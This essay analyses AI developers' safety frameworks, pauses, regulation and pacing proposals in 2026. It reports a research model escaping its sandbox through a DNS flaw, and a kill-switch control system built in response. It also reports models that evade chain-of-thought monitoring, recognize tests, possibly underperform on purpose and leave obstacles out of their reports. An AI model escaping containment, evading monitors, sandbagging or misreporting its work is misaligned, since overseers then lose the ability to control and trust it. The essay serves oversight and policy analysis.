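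In OpenAI's defence, it announced stricter controls together with the warning, including isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, encryption of the weights and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. The clause calls for safeguards that OpenAI has specified, and a company that stops all work that doesn't meet a new standard arguably fulfils the clause's purpose. A complete halt might also have stopped safety research on the model. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

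The standard was still changing, which weakens this defence. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that over the preceding weeks it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements. If it was still defining them after 7 August, it had not fully specified the Critical safeguards when it allowed part of the work to continue. OpenAI probably met the purpose of the halt for its riskiest work, but it is doubtful that it met the literal text throughout August.

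It is harder for outsiders to judge whether OpenAI met the requirement for sufficient safeguards. OpenAI, which both wrote and applied the standard, concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It published a good deal of evidence, but version 2 has no numerical limit or list of Critical safeguards that anyone could check this conclusion against.

OpenAI did not update the framework in time. It had said only that it expected to, which is weaker than a promise, but the update mattered because it would have let the company agree on Critical safeguards before it had a valuable model waiting for release. A blog post about Astra's safeguards describes what OpenAI did for one model and does not commit the company to do the same for the next.

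OpenAI acknowledged on 18 August that recent signals meant it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It planned to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release. This is a sensible response to the July incident, in which the danger came from a model's behaviour in a test and had little to do with customers.

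Others were less impressed by the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases, but "neither is stopping". Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevent the misaligned behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. That claim is hard to accept at face value, because Axios also noted that every major AI laboratory had recently reported cyber incidents.

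### A second escape and a shelved model

On 20 September, weeks after OpenAI introduced its new controls, a research model in training reached an outside chatbot, even though it was supposed to have no internet access. It exploited a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses.

The monitoring system flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but stopping the run took much longer. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, that staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and that somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

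OpenAI had an accurate alarm and a responder, but no reliable way to carry out the responder's decision to stop an incident. In the July incident, the alarm would have come 30 hours before the breach, but a faster attack could do its damage in two and a half hours.

OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. After July, it had kept a few connections between its training systems and the internet for tasks such as logging and authentication. During the pause, it had AI agents attack these connections and found weaknesses in almost every one. When training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI cut the models off from the live internet. Two months later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

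OpenAI also built a central system called Control Room. The software running a model must get permission from Control Room before the model can produce more output, so a researcher can stop a job within 35 seconds without relying on the job's own code. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that if Control Room itself fails, frontier research models lose permission to run until it works again. This is the safer default because an attacker cannot keep a model running by disabling Control Room. Control Room does not prevent a model from trying something dangerous, and a person or monitor still has to decide to use it.

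In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned to release in October. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed "within scope and authorization" and how it reported its work to users.

OpenAI attributed the decision to the model's tendencies and did not mention a new capability threshold. This still fits the logic of version 2. For a model with dangerous cyber abilities, staying within its authority is one of the safeguards, so a model that does this badly may be unfit for release even if it is no more capable than its predecessor. The decision is also the clearest case of OpenAI giving up a planned product over safety, and it came while OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic.

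### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, along with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach High in AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's statement covers only models "released to the public," which leaves open whether an internal model had reached High in self-improvement earlier. The main danger in that category comes from models working inside the company, where they could speed up research or corrupt it, so a public release date is a poor measure of when the danger began.

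The next day, OpenAI published an account of how it manages risk from training to release. It wrote that the Hugging Face incident had shown that a sandbox alone could not contain a highly capable model. It described using several layers of isolation, monitoring and alignment, with written safety cases during training. This is close to the broader approach OpenAI had promised in August, but OpenAI did not issue it as a new Preparedness Framework. By then, OpenAI had released a second generation of Critical models, 77 days after designating the first, under a framework that still had no Critical standard.

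In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes at length some troubling results from the GPT-6.2 system card. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Both new models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI also found that they had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted their refusals in response.

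Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with reporting these results plainly and admitting that the model had reached High in self-improvement, but he did not expect its extra monitoring and alignment checks to be enough "if it mattered most". His concern is well founded for monitoring of written reasoning, because OpenAI now depends on this monitoring in both training and its products, and two successive versions of Astra have been better than their predecessors at avoiding it.

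The biology results conflicted. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, and some scores fell. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. Mowshowitz suspected that the model had recognized the tests and underperformed, but the disagreement could also come from differences between the tests. It is therefore unclear how close the model is to the Critical threshold in biology.

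OpenAI has nevertheless begun preparing for the Critical threshold in biology. It is developing four detailed scenarios of how a model at that level could lead to severe harm, and will use them to plan safeguards. This time, it started before any test left it unable to rule out that a model had reached the threshold.

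## Who decides, and what competition does to the commitments

The four steps protect people only if the developer acts on a warning, and so far the developer has also decided what counts as one. OpenAI wrote its own thresholds. Its staff run most of the tests, its leadership judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company can rewrite the framework. When a rival is close behind, OpenAI has reasons to be lenient in each of these decisions, because setting a threshold slightly higher or calling a result inconclusive can save months.

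OpenAI may use these powers well. Outsiders still need to know what the written rules would stop a less careful leadership from doing.

### What the written frameworks guarantee

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) uses affordance theory to examine what version 2 of the framework obliges anyone to do. The theory describes which actions an object makes possible and how strongly it encourages or discourages them. A speed bump, for example, discourages fast driving but does not prevent it.

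They labelled the framework's provisions by strength, according to whether each one allows, encourages, discourages, requests, demands or refuses an action. Only demands and refusals can't be circumvented. They applied these labels to three actors: OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. To judge the framework's coverage, they compared it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from published research into 24 groups.

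Coggins and colleagues found no demands in the framework. They found requests for some evaluation in three of the 24 groups and for some research in three more. The framework allows the chief executive to reject the advisory group's recommendations or decide without it. The only provision they labelled a refusal prevents the advisory group from blocking the leadership.

This result follows partly from the method. Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework cannot demand anything because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That is true of every voluntary policy, so it does not show that OpenAI's is worse than others. Their details about who appoints the advisory group and who can overrule it are more useful, because a company could readily change those arrangements.

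Two of their other points are weaker. They conclude that the framework encourages the release of models with "medium" capability, because OpenAI dropped that level, saying it had played no operational role. But a framework can require no extra safeguards at some level without recommending release. They also doubt the board committee's independence because the chief executive, Sam Altman, helped lead it, but he had left in September 2024, a year before they published. Their more general doubt about the board has better support, since its attempt to remove Altman in 2023 failed within days.

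Other developers' frameworks are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded 12 frameworks in December 2025 on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper is by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

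The researchers also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice among its competitors on each criterion would score 54 percent overall.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies need the least new science to improve. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, though Anthropic scored 75 percent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

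The SaferAI researchers also found that many companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development. An outsider cannot easily show that a company has broken such a promise. Some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without explaining why.

These percentages measure how closely written policies match SaferAI's standard, which some of the same researchers had helped to write. The study graded whether a commitment was present without judging its quality, and a company may do more or less than it promises, so the percentages do not measure how safe a company is. Anthropic's leading score predates the February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

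### When a rival moves first

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework includes a rule for competition. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. As Coggins and colleagues quote the clause, three conditions then apply:

1. OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
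2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning behind the clause is that a safeguard achieves little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Blocking a biologist's legitimate question denies them useful help, and the block may bring little benefit if anyone can get the answer from a rival's model. The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom.

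How much a second unsafe model adds to the danger depends on whether both models fail for the same people. Suppose an attacker has a 30 percent chance of getting dangerous help from the rival's model and a 1 percent chance with OpenAI's. If the two chances are independent, the attacker's chance of succeeding with at least one is about 31 percent. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until its own figure is 25 percent, the combined chance rises to about 48 percent:

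1 − (1 − 0.30) × (1 − 0.25) = 0.475

OpenAI would still be more protective than its rival, but the overall risk would have risen by half. At the other extreme, if everyone who could get help from OpenAI's model could already get it from the rival's, the combined chance would stay at 30 percent. Protection therefore depends mostly on the first condition, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition has been met.

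A standard based on competitors can also decline gradually. If every developer promises only to be somewhat better than the worst, one careless release lowers the standard for all of them. The SaferAI researchers warned of this collective weakening, since several companies measure risk relative to competitors. Coggins and colleagues see OpenAI's clause as evidence that developers will race to the bottom unless someone regulates them.

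Anthropic changed its promise more directly. Since February 2026, its policy no longer commits it to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over competitors. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose influence and the chance to study the most advanced models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract talented staff, which pressures other companies to copy them. This works best for the leading company, and he admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that if Anthropic's own standards are inadequate, pulling others into both the Race to the Top and the race to stay ahead is not worthwhile.

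A pledge to pause that depends on having a lead may not bind a company at all in a close race, where the temptation to cut corners is strongest. Amodei writes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a comfortable lead could pause even without the pledge. A conditional pledge needs a rule for what counts as a significant lead and someone outside the company to apply it.

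### Pauses that no one could compel

Developers nevertheless made pauses in 2026 that set them back. OpenAI delayed Astra, stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, which Amodei said had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

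In November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of the weights. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic moved staff to security work during the delay and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January.

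If a company leads its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay gives up half of that lead. A sacrifice that large counts against the view that competition makes all restraint impossible. But Tech Trenches, a personal blog, fairly objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training begins, and that Anthropic decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares.

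There is some outside evidence that the delay happened. In October, Anthropic had told investors in the filing for its share sale that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. The blog's author thinks the delay was real because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day of Amodei's essay, but this is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because an index was adding the company that day, which would have forced some funds to buy.

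Anthropic delayed its model even though it had removed its strict promise to pause nine months earlier. OpenAI stopped training in September although its framework had no written safeguards for Critical models. In both cases the leaders' judgement mattered more than the written policy. This is encouraging while the leaders are willing to give up a competitive lead, but they can change their minds, and a company with public shareholders may find the next pause harder to justify. The pauses therefore support the premise that developers will act on a warning, but only for these companies under these leaders, and only when the delay is a matter of weeks.

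### Laws, audits and outside evaluators

Governments and outside organisations have begun to take over some of these decisions, though so far they mostly check what the developer has written.

| Remedy | What it requires | Who enforces it | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
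| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | State attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, enforceable for these models since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, test models, secure them and report serious incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
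| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Access for outsiders similar to an employee's | Nobody | None |

California's law partly addresses the concern raised by Coggins and colleagues, because it makes a company's voluntary promises enforceable with fines. But the SaferAI researchers point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation, and vague wording makes a violation harder to prove. A company that promises to halt training at a particular test score therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises to "consider" halting.

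Companies can respond by writing a separate document for the law. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. This can be reasonable, since the legal definitions differ from the companies' own. Mowshowitz worries that a company will submit one assessment for the law and keep another "for real". The document with the stricter promises might then have no legal force.

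Illinois has a law on audits, which address a different weakness because an auditor can use internal records to establish whether a company did what it claimed. But an auditor who checks a company only against its own framework has no basis for objecting that the framework is too weak. Whether audits improve safety therefore depends on who sets the standard as well as who does the checking.

The EU has the strongest powers. The European Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. For a company with $40 billion in annual turnover, the largest fine would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. The code that helps companies comply also requires forecasts and safety margins, so the EU's rules come closest to covering all four steps.

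Even the EU relies on companies to report serious incidents. The AI Act requires them to do so without undue delay, but people disagree about which events qualify. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public store of code for the Ruby programming language, and has not said whether it reported a breach in Australia. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. It favours a broader reading of the duty and better incentives to report voluntarily. Without these reports, regulators lose one of the few sources of warning that don't depend on a company's own tests.

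Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all signed the White House accord, so it covers more of the American industry than either state law does directly. But because the accord is voluntary, a company that ignores it faces embarrassment but no penalty.

Embedded evaluators work inside a company and would see much more than an ordinary auditor, including unreleased models, internal discussions and safety decisions as they happen. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and OpenAI matched the commitment. Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but thinks neither company has given evaluators the full access it implied, because each has intellectual property to protect and such access is expensive and inconvenient. METR's study of Anthropic supports his point, since the company removed from it most of the evidence METR found most useful.

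An evaluator without the power to stop anything can still make the cycle work better, because an outsider will know if a company's leadership ignores a warning. That helps only if the evaluator may publish without the company's permission and can withstand losing access afterwards. Otherwise the company controls the evaluator much as it controls its own safety team.

All these measures apply to developers one at a time, so they do little to ease the fear of falling behind. In September, a letter released by the New York State Assembly (2026) urged frontier developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. Its signatories presented this as an addition to government action. Two months later, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic published their own proposals.

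### Common limits and successive thresholds

Under the "common limits" that Pachocki proposed on 22 November, developers would agree not to pass a certain level until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Davidmanheim quotes Pachocki's example of a milestone, which is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Once developers reached it, they would agree on a new limit and milestone.

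OpenAI's existing thresholds each concern a particular danger, while a common limit on perplexity would stop a developer at a level of general capability even if no one had found anything dangerous. The limit would therefore protect against abilities that nobody has thought to test for. It would also reduce the need for accurate forecasts of particular dangers, since the developer would have to wait for the milestone however long it took.

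The proposal is still an outline. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, and OpenAI employees told critics that he was not making a specific proposal.

Altman and Brockman developed the idea in an essay on 30 November. They argue that even an AI system perfectly aligned with human values could leave people without control if its intelligence went too far beyond their understanding, so society should decide how far AI may surpass people. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* summarizes their two principles, that the limit should rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before crossing each threshold.

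The new proposal's first threshold would concern whether people can still oversee what models do. This makes protection part of the threshold, whereas the Preparedness Framework judges the two separately. Under the proposal, whether a given model is acceptable might depend on how good monitoring is that year.

Altman and Brockman argue for common rules because a developer that slows down alone cannot know whether others are doing the same. This reason fits OpenAI's own experience in September. But Diario TI, citing The Next Web, points out that their essay does not say where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen if a company broke it. The essay also gives governments no specific role, and without these details the proposal is only an invitation to make an agreement.

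### A speed limit set by law

Amodei published his essay on the same day. He rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes a law with five parts. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, describes them:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before they train or deploy powerful models.
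- Government-approved testers and auditors could block an unsafe model.
- Independent evaluators would have employee-like access inside each company.
- A new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build a more capable successor.
- Companies could not train or deploy increasingly capable models until they met matching safety standards.

Under the second and fifth parts, the developer would no longer have the final say on the most important decision, because somebody else could refuse permission. Mowshowitz supports these ideas but wants to know who would audit the risk assessments and whether the tests would have any force. A company that follows only the letter of the rules could probably write a report that meets them. Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had complied with the new law, and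 would let states set stricter rules.

The waiting period is a new kind of safeguard, aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, each faster than the last. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version for its own models, with an exemption for safety work.

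A simple calculation shows how much the wait might achieve. Suppose that developing the next model takes 180 days at the present speed of research, and that the newest model would make research s times as fast. During a wait of w days, work continues at the old speed:

time to the next model = w + (180 − w) / s

| Waiting period | If the new model doubles research speed | If it makes research ten times as fast |
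|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

If the new model only doubles the speed of research, Anthropic's 14-day wait adds a week. If AI has automated most research, a 90-day wait stretches an 18-day cycle to more than three months. The rule therefore has the largest effect when progress is most dangerous, without anyone having to forecast when that will be. Three months is enough to test a new model thoroughly and study how it behaves, but much too short to develop new security or laws, so a developer would still have to start work on those based on a forecast.

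The rule has gaps. If it covers only models much more capable than the last, a company could avoid it by making many small improvements. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research, even though methods for controlling a model can also make it more useful. An outside evaluator with access to the company's computing records could check those decisions much better than someone who has only read its blog posts.

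### Objections to a common slowdown

Measurement is the most immediate difficulty. Common limits require a number that means the same thing at every company, and raw perplexity figures do not. Outsiders also cannot repeat OpenAI's test, because its code is private. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing, but thought it much better than training compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Amodei also welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure.

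In his reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman made the more basic objection that a limit on pretraining leaves developers free to improve a model afterwards. Davidmanheim agreed that such a limit would not be enough by itself. Even a limit on finished models would let companies keep discovering better training methods, and capability could jump when the limit rose or when someone outside the agreement stole those methods. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on the computing power companies may use, or delays before they deploy a model.

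He also doubts that anyone knows how to obtain strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, Pachocki's milestone will be either too easy to meet or out of reach for a long time, and Amodei's safety standards have the same problem. A fixed 90-day wait avoids this problem because it ends whether or not anyone has found such evidence, but that also means its end doesn't show that the model is safe.

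Another objection is that regulation protects the companies already in the lead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that if only rich laboratories can afford to comply, they will end up writing the rules and keeping others out. He also asks who would control the officials with the power to shut a model down. Scientific American reported similar suspicions in June, when Anthropic called for a slowdown just after filing confidentially to sell shares.

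A company can profit from a justified rule, so its motives are little help in judging the rule. The costs for smaller firms depend on whom the law covers. Rules that apply only to the most capable models exempt most start-ups but make it harder for a new company to reach the frontier. Legislators could reduce the advantage this gives the leading companies by funding the testing publicly and having an agency, rather than those companies, write the standards. Le Pogam's concern about officials is a good reason to publish their decisions and allow appeals.

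Domestic rivals may refuse to join a voluntary agreement. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying one. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. This is an argument for a law, which would bind Google too.

Others find the proposals far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". A ban would replace the four steps with a fixed limit, though officials would still have to measure how close a model was to that limit.

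American law cannot bind developers in China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a general slowdown as an extremely complex form of arms control, which would need well-resourced developers in several countries to agree. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the calculation above, if new models double the speed of research, a 90-day wait sets a developer back 45 days per generation. After four generations, or about a year and a half, a six-month lead would be gone unless Chinese developers also slowed down.

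Amodei proposes slowing China by other means, mainly tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, while seeking cooperation on safety. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, and that rivals who can follow the frontier might not be able to advance it much alone. Neither point helps if a rival can steal the newest model's weights, because the lead would then disappear whatever the speed limit. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei giving better protection of the weights as one of the two main reasons for Anthropic's delay.
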